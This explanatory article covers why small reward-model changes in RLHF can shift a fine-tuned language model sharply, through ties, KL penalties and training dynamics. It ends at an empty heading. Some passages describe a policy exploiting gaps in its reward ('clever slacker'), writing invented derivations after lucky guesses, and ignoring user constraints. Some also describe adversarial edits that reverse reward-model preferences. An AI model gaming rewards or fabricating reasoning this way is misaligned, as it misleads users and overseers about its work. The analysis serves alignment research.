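# Why small changes to a reward model can cause large changes in a fine-tuned language model

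## What does it mean to change a reward model slightly?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses people prefer. Developers collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, use them to train a second model (the reward model) to give responses a numerical score, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, was a prominent early example. Some developers now collect the judgments from another AI model instead of from people, but most of what follows still applies.

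A fine-tuned language model's behaviour depends heavily on the reward model. Many different behaviours can earn nearly the same reward, so two reward models that perform equally well on test data may produce language models that behave differently. How often this happens, and how severe it is, depends partly on how changes are measured, because a change in reward or behaviour can be small by one measure and large by another. Some of the difference between two trained models also comes from chance rather than the reward.

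### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good responses. This produces the reference model, from which reinforcement learning later starts.

In the second stage annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, to an older model's bare "Jacob Zuma". The reward model is usually a language model too, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for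 paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. Then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to choose either. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and one that scores 3 higher has a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

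Reinforcement learning is the third stage. Researchers call the language model in this stage the policy, since it acts as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. Left unchecked, this can push the policy towards odd text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore charge the policy for leaving the reference model, and the full objective is to maximise

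E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength, so a smaller β gives the reward more weight.

One variant of this setup, training with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the software passes a test. Another, best-of-n selection, samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

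### What the preferences leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state in *Helping or Herding?* that if r fits the data, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits them equally well, where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Adding C(x) doesn't affect the policy either. The policy's probabilities for one prompt must add up to one, so training can only move probability between responses to that prompt, and any amount added to all their scores cancels out.

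Shifting the scores by a different amount for each prompt can affect selection when responses to different prompts are compared. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to pick the top 30 percent of responses from a pool that spanned 378 prompts. They then subtracted a baseline from each prompt's scores and picked again. This changed between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses, even though the rankings within each prompt stayed the same.

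A more serious gap for RLHF is that annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), fitted scores are meaningfully comparable only between responses connected by similar training comparisons. For other responses, the reward model extrapolates. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot by itself guarantee a good policy. This general problem is called underspecification, which means that many models fit the training data equally well but differ on new inputs.

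Even the choice of which responses to compare affects the scores. Real preferences need not obey the Bradley–Terry formula. A group of annotators may favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences violate the formula, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developers sampled for comparison. Two teams that sampled different responses could therefore arrive at different rewards from the same annotators, even if neither team made an error.

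### How a reward changes, and by how much

The least deliberate change is a new seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and got widely varying scores for a single answer about who created Superman. Reordering the data alone can cause some spread. In pretraining runs of a model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0072 when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0082 when both did, so either change alone produced most of the variation.

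Developers also change rewards on purpose. They retrain on new comparisons, start from a newer base model, or have new annotators relabel old pairs. Relabeling can change the preferences because two reasonable annotators may disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. When the total reward combines several components, such as correctness, style and safety, developers may adjust the weight on one of them. The weight is a poor guide to the size of that change. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on the author's own training runs, Verma (2026) warns that a component whose scores vary a lot can dominate the total even at a small weight. Experimenters also sometimes add random noise to a reward to find out how much the policy depends on it.

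Whether a change to a reward model counts as slight depends on how it is measured. Theoretical work tends to use the largest change in the score of any response, written ε. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), for example, measures the distance between two rewards this way. A bound on ε covers every response the policy could give, so it is useful in proofs but nearly impossible to check in practice. Practitioners can instead compute the average change in score on a test set, or the change in ranking accuracy (the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order).

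These measures can give opposite results. Banerjee and colleagues ran their ten reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of accepted and rejected responses, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance across the ten models for the accepted response's score and for the gap between the accepted and rejected scores.

| Type of prompt | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap |
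|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |

The reward models' raw scores typically deviated by around two points on both reasoning and chat prompts, with slightly more disagreement on reasoning. But the policy responds to the gap between the two responses' scores, and the models nearly agreed on that gap for reasoning prompts while differing substantially for chat. Most of their disagreement on reasoning prompts was a shift common to both responses, which doesn't affect the gap.

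Ranking accuracy measures whether a reward model puts responses in the right order, but not how far apart it scores them, so a model that barely separates good responses from bad ones can be as accurate as one that separates them widely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. Two equally accurate reward models can also make errors on different pairs. If each ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly, they could disagree on as many as 60 percent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski observed less disagreement between retrained copies of one configuration, at 15 to 19 percent of the pairs within a prompt, but an accuracy figure alone would not have revealed it.

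Some researchers have designed distances that ignore irrelevant differences between rewards. The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), ignores constant shifts, scale, and certain ways of moving reward between the steps of a task. *STARC* (2023) gives the exact conditions under which two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, for example, preserves the order. The STARC result is for reward without a KL penalty. In RLHF, doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving β, so a distance that ignores scale would treat two rewards as identical even though they train different policies.

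### How much did the behaviour change?

The most common measure of behaviour is the average score of the policy's responses, under the reward model or on a benchmark. It is easy to compute, but two policies can have the same average even when their responses are quite different.

The total variation distance between two policies π and π′ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of responses. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never give the same response. For a single prompt, it equals half the sum of |π(y) − π′(y)| over all responses y. If the distance is 0.02, no behaviour has become more or less frequent by over 2 percentage points. But the distance can be large even when the change matters very little. If a policy starts opening every answer with "Certainly", its distance from the previous policy is close to 1, though many users would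 never notice the change.

The rate of a named behaviour, such as the share of responses that refuse a request or flatter the user, falls between these measures. People usually want to know this rate, though it covers only behaviours somebody thought to count. It can also reveal changes in rare behaviours. If a harmful kind of response goes from one in 10,000 to one in 100, it becomes a hundred times more common, but the average score may hardly change and total variation distance can rise by less than 0.01. Two rates for the same task can move in opposite directions. After one of Verma's training runs, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

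A large change in reward can have almost no effect on the trained policy. Suppose a new reward model gives a top score to a meaningless string of symbols that the old one scored at the bottom. The two rewards are then almost as far apart as possible by the ε measure, but a policy that almost never produces the string gets almost no push towards it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if two rewards differ only on responses that are improbable enough at the start, the policies trained on them stay within a chosen total variation distance of each other for a given length of training. The result holds for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, and the starting probability it permits for those responses shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Conversely, a change with a tiny ε can have a large effect on behaviour when two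 responses are tied or nearly tied for the highest reward.

### Three sources of randomness

Imagine that a team retrains its reward model, trains a new policy against it, and finds that the policy flatters users in 7 percent of responses where the old one did so in 4 percent. It would be natural to blame the new reward model. But the team also ran the policy training afresh, and that training involves chance even when the reward stays fixed. And it estimated both rates from a limited number of sampled responses, so a second sample from the very same policy would have given a somewhat different figure. The measured rate is really a sum:

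measured rate = overall average + effect of the reward model + effect of the policy run + sampling error.

Separating the effect of the reward model from variation in policy training and sampling error requires repeating both training and evaluation. Training several policies on one reward model shows how much policy training varies, and evaluating one policy repeatedly shows the sampling error. The difference that remains between reward models after accounting for both is the effect of the reward. A team that trains only one policy per reward model cannot distinguish the effect of the reward from variation in policy training, however many responses it samples. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two effects, though on small control tasks rather than language models. The experiment trained all 25 combinations of five reward functions and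 five training seeds. In one grid-world task, where an agent has to open a locked door, the choice of reward function appeared to matter more than the seed.

Sampling error is the easiest of the three to reduce. For a model that gets about half its answers right, Verma puts the 95 percent margin at 16 points either way with 36 test questions and at 3 points with 1,000. Researchers still mistake sampling error for an effect of training. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with five seeds and compared the sets of hard problems, which the model solved at most a tenth of the time. The sets from different seeds overlapped by 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The sets from two evaluations of one unchanged model, with 32 responses per problem, overlapped by only 0.80. Sampling alone could therefore produce about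 81 percent of the disagreement that a reader would have attributed to training.

In other studies, scores vary more from retraining than from evaluation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) removed chance from the evaluation by fixing the test questions and always taking the model's most probable next word. Retraining with new seeds still moved the scores about twice as much as the 3.4-point error bar that a test of that size implies. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) found almost no evaluation variance in an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The training seed explained at most 10 percent of the spread in outcomes. The rest came from which training data the run drew and from differences between runs that the seed did not control. Giving two policies the same seed therefore does not remove chance from the comparison.

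## Why can a tiny change in reward switch which policy is best?

Suppose a language model can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with rewards of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.20, and there is no KL penalty, so only reward counts. An optimal policy never gives C, but it can divide its probability between A and B in any proportion, because every split earns 1.00. An even split is therefore optimal, but if the reward for B rises by 0.001, the only optimal policy is to give B every time.

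| Response | Old reward | Old policy | New reward | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 50% | 1.000 | 0% |
| B | 1.000 | 50% | 1.001 | 100% |
| C | 0.200 | 0% | 0.200 | 0% |

The total variation distance between the two policies is half of 0.5 + 0.5, which is 0.5. A smaller bonus would have caused the same jump, since adding a millionth to B's reward also makes it the only best response. The size of the jump depends on how many responses tie. If m responses tie and the policy splits evenly among them, each has probability 1/m, and a bonus for one of them moves the other (m − 1)/m of the probability onto it. With ten tied responses the distance is 0.9, and with a hundred it is 0.99. By contrast, response C's reward could rise by 0.79 without changing the policy.

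Xu set out the general theory behind this example in *The Policy Cliff*. The theory traces how a change in reward affects the values of the model's choices, then the set of best choices, and finally the policy. The values change gradually, but the set of best choices can change abruptly.

### Values change gradually

Xu treats writing as a series of choices. At each step, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word) that the model picks. Any action may earn a reward, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. When γ is 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as γ¹⁰, or about 0.35. The optimal value of an action is the total discounted reward if the model takes that action and makes the best possible choices afterwards.

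If no reward changes by more than ε, then no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). For any given plan for the rest of the text, the change in reward adds or removes at most ε at the first step, γε at the second, γ²ε at the third, and so on, for a total of at most ε/(1 − γ). Since no plan's value changes by more than this, the highest value doesn't either. The bound is 10ε when γ is 0.9 and 100ε when γ is 0.99.

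In RLHF the reward model usually scores a response once, when it is finished, and developers often apply no discount (γ = 1). The formula doesn't work in that case, but since each response gets only one score, its value changes by at most ε. We can then treat a whole response as one action, as in the example with A, B and C.

### The set of best actions can shrink abruptly

In each state, an optimal policy must take the action with the highest value, no matter how small the margin. If several actions tie for the highest value, it may take any of them. Xu therefore asks how the set of best actions changes when the reward changes slightly.

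A tiny change in reward can switch which policy is best because Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result in optimisation, guarantees only one of two kinds of stability. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general definitions of both. The guaranteed kind is upper hemicontinuity, which means that for any boundary drawn around the set of best actions with some room to spare, the new set stays inside that boundary for every small enough change in reward. Such a change therefore cannot make a clearly worse action one of the best. For example, Response C trails by 0.80, and a change of 0.001 cannot close that gap.

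Lower hemicontinuity would give the opposite guarantee, that every action that was among the best still has a best action close to it after a small change in reward. Ties violate this guarantee. If responses A and B tie for best, even the slightest increase in B's reward removes A from the set of best actions, although a small change cannot add bad actions to the set.

Xu derives two results about policies from this. If every state has a unique best action under the current reward and all rewards close to it, the optimal policy is continuous in the reward. For a robot that chooses a steering angle, this would mean that a slightly different reward produces a slightly different angle. A language model picks from a finite vocabulary, in which no token lies between two others, so continuity means that a small enough change in reward doesn't change the optimal policy at all.

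If several actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the optimal policy jump. A policy that always picks one of the tied actions can switch entirely to another, and one that splits evenly among m tied actions can shift by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m.

Proving this for a long text is harder than for a single choice, because a reward late in the text also affects the values of earlier choices. Raising one reward to break a tie might upset comparisons elsewhere. Xu avoids the difficulty by working backwards from the values. Start with the optimal values under the old reward. Raise the value of one tied action by ε, and leave the actions it ties with where they are, so that it becomes the only best action in that state. Then find the reward that produces these new values. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the best value available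 in the next state, so

reward = value − γ × (best value in the next state).

No value has changed by more than ε, so the first term on the right has changed by at most ε and the second by at most γε. The new reward is therefore within (1 + γ)ε of the old one. As ε shrinks towards zero, the new reward approaches the old one, but the best action stays switched.

The theorem shows that some tiny change causes a jump, but not that every tiny change does. Adding 0.001 to both A and B preserves their tie, and adding 0.001 to C has no effect. Xu therefore stresses that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

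### What if there are no exact ties?

A learned reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so two responses will almost never get exactly the same score. If no responses tie exactly, Xu's continuity theorem applies and the discontinuity theorem doesn't. This is a fair objection to a literal reading of the theory, but the continuity theorem only guarantees that the policy stays the same for small enough changes, and it gives no bound on how small they must be.

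For a single choice, a short calculation gives the threshold. Let a be the best response under the reward r, and let δ be the reward gap between a and the next best response. A new reward r′ differs from r by at most ε on every response. The change does most to close the gap if it lowers a by ε and raises the runner-up by ε, which narrows the gap by 2ε. The best response can therefore switch only if

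2ε ≥ δ.

Now suppose that it does switch, to a response b. Then b scores at least as well as a under the new reward, so

r(b) ≥ r′(b) − ε ≥ r′(a) − ε ≥ r(a) − 2ε.

The new choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the old one by the original reward.

For example, suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 1.000, 0.999 and 0.200. The optimal policy gives A every time. If the reward for A falls by 0.0006 and the reward for B rises by 0.0006, the optimal policy gives B every time. The total variation distance between the two policies is 1, twice as large as in the example with an exact tie, because the old policy never gave B. Under the original reward, the new policy scores 0.001 lower than the old one.

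When rewards arrive at many steps, the same reasoning applies to the policies' values, which can each change by up to ε/(1 − γ). The best policy can then change only if 2ε/(1 − γ) ≥ δ, where δ is the gap in value. If γ is 0.99, changing the rewards by 0.001 could overturn a gap as large as 0.2.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a switch, because a change that shifts both responses' rewards equally leaves the gap between them the same. When developers retrain a reward model, the risk of a switch therefore depends on how much the gap changes. Across the ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained, the gap typically varied by about 1.5 points on chat prompts but only about 0.3 on reasoning prompts, so a half-point lead would be much safer on a reasoning prompt.

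### Stable reward, unstable behaviour

The bound of 2ε is reassuring to a developer who cares only about reward, but two responses with similar scores can otherwise be very different. A and B may be in different languages, or one may cite a real source and the other an invented one that the reward model failed to detect. Any property that the reward model does not score can change completely while reward falls by at most 2ε, so the change would barely show on a chart of average reward.

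Even properties that the reward includes can change a lot when the reward is a weighted sum of several scores. Suppose helpfulness and caution each have a weight of 0.50. One response scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.4 for caution, another scores 0.4 and 1.0, and both total 0.70. If developers raise the weight on caution to 0.51 and lower the weight on helpfulness to 0.49, the totals become 0.694 and 0.706. The optimal policy switches to the second response, and its helpfulness score falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

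Xu extends the theorems to policies trained on several rewards by assuming that the policy maximises a weighted sum of them. The weights may depend on the text so far, so that the coding reward counts for more on a coding prompt, but not on the rewards themselves. Changing each reward by at most ε then changes the sum by at most ε, so the results for a single reward still apply. Xu concedes that the assumption is a simplification, since a model in training might learn to weigh its objectives differently when one of the rewards changes.

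A deployed model answers many prompts, each with its own gap in reward between the best two responses. A change of size ε can switch the best response only on prompts where that gap is at most 2ε. The effect on overall behaviour then depends on whether the switches go in the same direction. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 100 have a flattering response and a plain one as the best two, with rewards less than 0.01 apart, and the flattering one has the higher reward on 50 of these. On the other 900, a plain response has the highest reward by a wide margin. The optimal policy therefore flatters on 50 prompts, or 5 percent.

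If the new reward model adds small random errors that are independent across prompts, about as many prompts switch to flattery as away from it, and the flattery rate stays near 5 percent. But if it adds 0.01 to the reward of every flattering response, flattery wins all the close contests and the rate doubles to 10 percent. A small, consistent bias can therefore change a model's overall character more than larger random errors do.

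### Why near-ties are common in language

The theory matters in practice because the best response usually wins by only a small margin. Most good responses in language have many close competitors, unlike in chess, where two moves often lead to clearly different outcomes.

The simplest reason is that people can express the same content in many ways. A response can start or end with the conclusion, use bullet points or paragraphs, and say "large" or "big". Annotators may have no consistent preference between such versions, so the preference data give the reward model little basis for scoring them differently.

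Some questions also have several equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 test prompts of this kind, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model does well on this part of the benchmark if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The leading reward models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100, so the rewards they gave equally correct answers were not always close together compared with the margin between right and wrong answers.

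If a reward model scores "red" slightly above "green", a policy that maximises the reward will answer "red" every time, even though nobody chose that preference and retraining could reverse it. Malik and colleagues included the spread in their measure partly because they want the training signal towards correct answers to be stronger than the signal that favours one correct answer over another.

Changing only the wording of a response can reverse a reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes ways to edit a response while keeping its meaning, from natural-sounding rewrites to deliberate attacks. One procedure alters the text repeatedly until the reward model prefers the response it originally ranked lower. Another appends stock phrases to test whether the reward model has learned to favour them. Such attacks show that the score can depend on differences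 a reader would consider irrelevant. Because they search for the worst case, they do not measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would reverse a preference.

A verifiable reward that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one makes all correct answers tie exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies then achieve the maximum average reward. A policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same average reward as one that spreads its answers across all the correct ones, and so does any mixture of the two.

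Pass/fail rewards make the policy fragile because they create many ties. Xu rejects the explanation that the abrupt step from 0 to 1 is the cause. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite, and every reward function on a finite set is continuous in the mathematical sense.

Reasoning creates even more ties. A mathematics problem may have an algebraic and a geometric solution, and each can be written out in countless ways. Individual tokens can also tie. A token's optimal value is calculated as if the model makes the best choices from then on, so without a discount, any opening token from which the model can still reach a correct answer has the maximum value of 1. That includes almost every token in the vocabulary, even an irrelevant one, if the model has room to recover.

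Finally, training leaves the response to many prompts undetermined. The objective averages reward only over the training prompts, so all ways of answering any other prompt tie exactly. The trained model still responds to such prompts, usually by carrying over habits from similar ones, but the training reward does not determine which habits. Xu's theory leaves out this problem by assuming that the policy is optimised at every state, though Xu notes that real training shapes a policy only through the states it encounters.

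### Incomplete rewards and deliberate tie-breakers

Ties are harmless if developers would be equally happy with any of the tied responses. They cause trouble when the responses differ in something that the developers care about but left out of the reward. Xu calls a policy that exploits such an omission a "clever slacker" and describes the situation with a sum:

true reward = training reward + missing reward.

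Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward. Suppose also that, in some state the policy reaches, one of the best actions by the training reward would earn more of the missing reward than the policy earns there on average. Then, by the theorem, the policy is not optimal for the true reward, because taking that action more often would earn more of the missing reward without reducing the training reward.

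Suppose a user asks for an answer in JSON, a data format that software can read. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer in any format, but the user would value the right format at another 0.5. A policy that answers correctly in plain prose gets the full training reward, but the user values its answer at only 1 out of a possible 1.5. Xu explains fabricated reasoning the same way. If only the final answer counts, a lucky guess followed by an invented derivation gets the same reward as an honest solution.

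As evidence, Xu cites 2025 experiments in which Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen models to reason by rewarding correct answers. For the general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of responses that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. The other three models also became more accurate but worse at following users' constraints.

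The theorem allows for this decline but does not predict it. Xu describes the policy as taking the path of least resistance, but nothing in the mathematics represents effort or resistance. If obedient and disobedient answers earned the same reward, the reward would not have favoured either, so something else must have caused the decline. Perhaps obeying the constraints made a correct answer slightly less likely, in which case the rewards were not equal. Or perhaps the model lost some of its earlier skill as training altered the weights that supported it. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

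Xu proved that, for any two tied actions and any ε above zero, some reward within ε of the original makes whichever action we choose strictly better than the other. Developers can use this to favor JSON answers over prose. Wherever the two tie, a small bonus for JSON will switch the optimal policy to JSON, even if the bonus is too small to outweigh correctness.

Xu's example of a successful tie-breaker is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck for controlling how long a model reasons. The prompt states a target length, and the reward is

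(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|,

with lengths in tokens. A correct answer that misses the target by 100 tokens loses 0.03. Since all correct answers earn the same 1, the penalty decides between them, and it would take a miss of more than 3,300 tokens to cancel the reward for correctness. The trained models learned to match the requested lengths. They were also more accurate than a baseline that enforced a hard token limit.

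This is good evidence that an extra reward term can determine which correct answer a model gives, but weaker evidence that a tiny term can. The coefficient is small, but it multiplies the number of tokens by which a response misses its target length. A response that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer. To test the theory directly, researchers could shrink the coefficient step by step and check whether the model's behaviour still changed by the same amount.

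An unintended tie-breaker works as well as one the developers designed. If annotators slightly prefer longer or more confident answers, the reward model may learn a small bonus for those traits, and that bonus then decides between responses that are otherwise equally good.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

All of these results compare exactly optimal policies. Real training starts from a particular model, improves it in small steps using sampled responses, and stops long before it reaches an optimum. Xu acknowledges that the theory leaves out this process, including the noise from sampling, and that nobody has systematically tested the theory's quantitative predictions.

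Razin and colleagues proved that nearly equal scores can make training very slow, so a very small reward gap may have little effect before training ends. Suppose a policy has two responses that start out equally likely, with one adjustable number for each. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the time until the better response reaches 90 percent probability is inversely proportional to the gap, so a gap of 0.001 takes 800 times as long as a gap of 0.80. A tiny change in reward can therefore switch the optimal policy while the trained policy stays close to an even split for the whole run.

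Some training algorithms remove this protection. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for training with verifiable rewards, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. While the group includes both right and wrong answers, the difference between them dominates the standard deviation, and a bonus of 0.001 has little effect. Once every answer is correct, the bonus is the only difference left. If half the group scores 1.000 and the other half 1.001, GRPO rescales the scores to roughly −1 and +1, just as it would if half the answers were wrong and half were right. A tie-breaking bonus can therefore have almost no effect early in training but a strong effect later.

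When responses tie exactly, the theory of optimal policies cannot predict which one a trained model will favour. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studied this case with a toy policy that chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. The policy was trained using GRPO without a KL penalty. In all five runs that started with the three correct outputs equally likely, each with a different seed, the policy ended up heavily favouring one of them. It favoured the same output in three runs and each of the other two in one run.

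Lochab and colleagues trace this to a feedback loop. An output that is sampled more often receives more upward updates, which makes it even more likely to be sampled. Outputs that become too rare to be sampled stop receiving updates and cannot recover. Chance decided the winner only because the initial probabilities of the correct outputs were balanced. When they were in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or even 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, the output that was initially most likely won in all five runs.

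When A and B have similar rewards, the starting model can also determine which one the policy settles on. If the starting model is much more likely to choose A, the policy could stay on A for a long time after a small bonus has made B the better choice. Two runs with identical rewards can also end with very different policies if the starting model is about equally likely to choose A or B.

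## Does the penalty for leaving the reference model remove the jump?

The examples so far left out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the best policy shifts smoothly instead of jumping when the reward changes slightly. If β, the weight on the penalty, is large, a small change in reward has a small effect. If β is as small as in some well-known training recipes, the shift is so fast that it hardly differs from a jump. Trained policies can also be less stable than the mathematics implies, because training does not always reach the best policy.

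### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and treat each complete response as one choice. The policy that maximises E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

A response's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward and divided by Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

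The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, where log is the natural logarithm. Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest only when π equals π*. There is exactly one optimal policy, even if many responses tie in reward. Dymetman therefore recommends thinking of the training as matching the target distribution π*.

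Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the log-odds:

log( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = log( π₀(a)/π₀(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

If two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero and the policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent, their rewards are again 1.00, 1.00 and 0.20, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives A 75 percent of the time, B 25 percent, and C less than 0.01 percent, so A and B stay in the ratio of 3 to 1. Xu calls the KL penalty a tie-breaker because it favours whichever of the tied policies is closest to the reference model.

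Without a penalty, adding 0.001 to B's reward would make B the only optimal response. With the penalty, the same change raises B's probability from 25.0 to 25.2 percent when β is 0.1, and to 99.99 percent when β is 0.0001.

### From a jump to a slope

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two responses, and the first has a reward 0.1 higher than the second. A retrained reward model shifts each score by ε = 0.1, lowering the first and raising the second, so the second now leads by 0.1. Without a penalty, the fine-tuned model's probability of giving the first response would drop from 100 percent to zero.

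| β | First response, old reward | First response, new reward | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.99 |

At β = 0.02, the probability of the first response still does not jump in the mathematical sense. If the reward gap gradually closed and reversed, the probability would pass through every value between 99.3 and 0.7 percent. But a developer comparing the two trained policies would see one that almost always gives the first response and one that almost never does.

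This example is the worst case for its values of ε and β. If no reward changes by more than ε, each factor exp(r(y)/β) grows or shrinks by at most a factor of exp(ε/β), so the odds of any set of responses change by at most a factor of exp(2ε/β). Such a change in odds moves the most probability when it carries a set from somewhat below one half to equally far above it. The total variation distance is therefore at most

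(exp(ε/β) − 1) / (exp(ε/β) + 1), which is always less than ε/(2β).

The effect depends only on the ratio of ε to β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. A β of 0.1 is a fairly strong penalty for a pass/fail reward of 0 or 1. But on the chat prompts that Banerjee and colleagues tested, a typical change in the reward gap between two responses was 1.5 points, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by about three million.

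The same arithmetic applies to whole categories of responses. If a new reward model adds a bonus b to every flattering response, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(b/β), regardless of the other rewards. Suppose a policy flatters in 5 percent of its responses to a prompt and the bonus is 0.01. The new rate is 5.5 percent if β is 0.1, 8 percent if β is 0.02, and 99.9 percent if β is 0.001.

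### Entropy bonuses and Xu's bound

Xu proves a similar result for a different kind of penalty. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and entropy regularisation adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/α), so it never has to choose between tied actions. If no reward changes by more than ε, the total variation distance between the old and new policies in any one state is at most

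ε / ( 2α(1 − γ) ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) again reflects the effect of later rewards on an action's value, and 1/(2α) limits how far a change in values can shift the probabilities.

Once ε reaches 2α(1 − γ), the bound is at least 1 and gives no information. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.002 is enough. Without a discount (γ = 1), the bound is infinite unless we again treat a whole response as one action. The bound also covers only one choice of token. In a response of several hundred tokens, small differences at each step can add up to a large difference in the finished text.

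Although Xu proves the bound only for entropy regularisation, a short identity connects the two penalties. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the KL penalty as

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + E[ log π₀(y) ].

A KL penalty of strength β is therefore an entropy bonus of weight β plus an extra reward of β log π₀(y), which favors responses that are likely under the reference model. This extra reward stays the same when developers change the reward model, so it does not make the policy more sensitive to such changes. A pure entropy bonus raises the probability of every alternative, including meaningless tokens, and Xu describes this added randomness as the tradeoff for stability. The KL penalty instead spreads probability mainly over text that the reference model might have produced.

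### How small gaps cause mode collapse

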